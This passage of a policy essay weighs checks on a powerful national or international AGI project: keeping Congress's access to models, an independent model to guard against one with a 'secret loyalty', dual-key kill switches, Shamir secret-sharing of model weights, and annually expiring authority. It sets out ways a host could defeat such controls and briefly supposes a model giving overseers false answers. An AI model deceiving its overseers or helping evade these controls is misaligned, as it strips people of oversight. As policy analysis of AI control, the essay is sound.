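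The executive currently has the advantage in access to AI. Forethought reports that under a recent executive order, parts of the US government can use frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. In the first section's example of a fast takeoff, the final generation of models takes about 23 days to build. A 30-day lead could therefore leave Congress more than a generation behind.

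*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) finds that AI could strengthen institutions by improving their records and reducing corruption, but that much depends on whether it supports human oversight or replaces it. A committee that simply accepted its AI's conclusions would no longer be providing that oversight.

The overseers would also need a model that the project had not built. A committee that used the project's own model to investigate might get a false answer if that model had a secret loyalty. Competing companies could supply an independent model, but not if a national project had absorbed them all, so Congress might have to keep at least one laboratory running outside the project. An international project could let each member's parliament choose its own supplier, if the treaty allowed any frontier models outside the project.

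Better AI would help overseers detect and prove abuse, but it would not give judges officers to enforce their rulings. Someone, or some law-following AI, would still have to obey them.

### Dividing the machines and the weights

Besides its voting rules, Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" plan includes kill switches and divided weights, mainly in case the United States tries to take the project for itself. The project would encrypt the weights, and six of the nine founders would have to agree to unlock them. It would also spread its non-US data centres among the other eight founders.

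Spreading out the data centres would leave the other members some bargaining power, but the eight smaller founders would have an average of only about 6% of the computing power each, against 50% for the United States. If the United States seized its half, it would lose the rest. If its AI could then double the efficiency of its own software every three months, it would make up the loss in three months.

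A kill switch could be quicker, and nuclear weapons offer a precedent. From 1959 to 1963 the Royal Air Force operated 60 American-built Thor missiles, which could be launched only with both a British and an American key. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, after members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy worried that an ally's troops could seize them. With these locks, an ally could hold a weapon on its own soil without being able to use it.

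A data centre is harder to lock than a bomb because it has to run all the time. If the switch works by sending a stop signal, the host can block it by cutting the cable. A safer design would let the chips run only while the other members kept renewing permission, so cutting the cable would shut them down. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends research into controls built into AI chips, though mainly to verify international agreements. A government with physical possession of the chips and AGI to help it might eventually defeat such controls.

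Shared switches would also create a new risk of wrongful shutdown. If each of nine members had a 1% chance per year of misusing its switch or losing control of it to hackers, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown would be about 9% a year. Requiring two members to act together would make wrongful shutdowns rarer, but it would also make a seizure harder to stop.

Dividing the weights has a firmer mathematical basis. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret so that any chosen number of people can recover it, while a smaller group learns nothing. For the six-founder rule, the project would encrypt the weights with a secret number. It would then choose a random curve described by a polynomial of degree five, which crosses the vertical axis at that number, and give each founder a different point on the curve. Six points determine the curve and therefore the number.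 With five points, every possible number remains equally likely. (In practice the arithmetic uses whole numbers that wrap round at a large prime.)

This protects a model in storage very well. But a data centre has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and a host that copied the decrypted weights would no longer need the other founders' points. Secure chips can make copying harder, but the division would still be more useful for a model that members had paused or not yet deployed than for one already running in the host's data centres.

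### Reasons to think the old checks might last

Concentrated power doesn't have to become permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's explanation is that those means depend on people whom AI could replace. Whether they are right depends largely on how quickly and completely AI replaces those people, and on how far one project gets ahead of everyone else.

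Replacing people with robots may take a long time. A government with AGI would still need workers to repair power lines and soldiers to control the streets until factories had built enough robots. The United States has about 1.3 million troops on active duty, and nobody could replace them all in a year at today's rate of robot production. But a leader might not need to replace them all. South Korea's President Yoon sent only about 1,600 soldiers the night he declared martial law.

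The project would also depend on foreign suppliers. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that the Dutch company ASML could remotely disable its most advanced chipmaking machines in Taiwan if China invaded. But the chips the project already had would keep working for years after a ban on new ones, which is a long time in a fast takeoff. Forethought thinks other countries could win access to the weights by threatening chip supplies. Such threats would be strongest before the project had all the chips it needed.

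AI might also spread too quickly for any one project to dominate. The best Chinese models, some of which anyone can download, are only months behind the American ones. If that continued, opponents of a power grab would have nearly the same tools as its leaders. But a lead of a few months could still be decisive if each generation of AI took only weeks to build.

Institutions have brought new concentrations of power under control before. James II of England kept a large army without Parliament's consent, and after his fall the Bill of Rights of 1689 made that illegal in peacetime. The first Mutiny Act, passed the same year, let courts martial punish soldiers for mutiny and desertion, but only for a limited time. Parliament renewed the power almost every year until 1879, so a king who wanted a disciplined army regularly needed Parliament's approval.

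Legislatures could make an AGI project's authority to operate expire every year, as Parliament's Mutiny Acts did with the army's power to discipline soldiers. But the Mutiny Acts worked because soldiers and officers knew when the law had changed and could act on it. An AI system would keep running after its authority expired unless its builders had designed it to stop. Congress, or the members of a coalition, would have to insist on that design while the project still needed their money, chips and staff.
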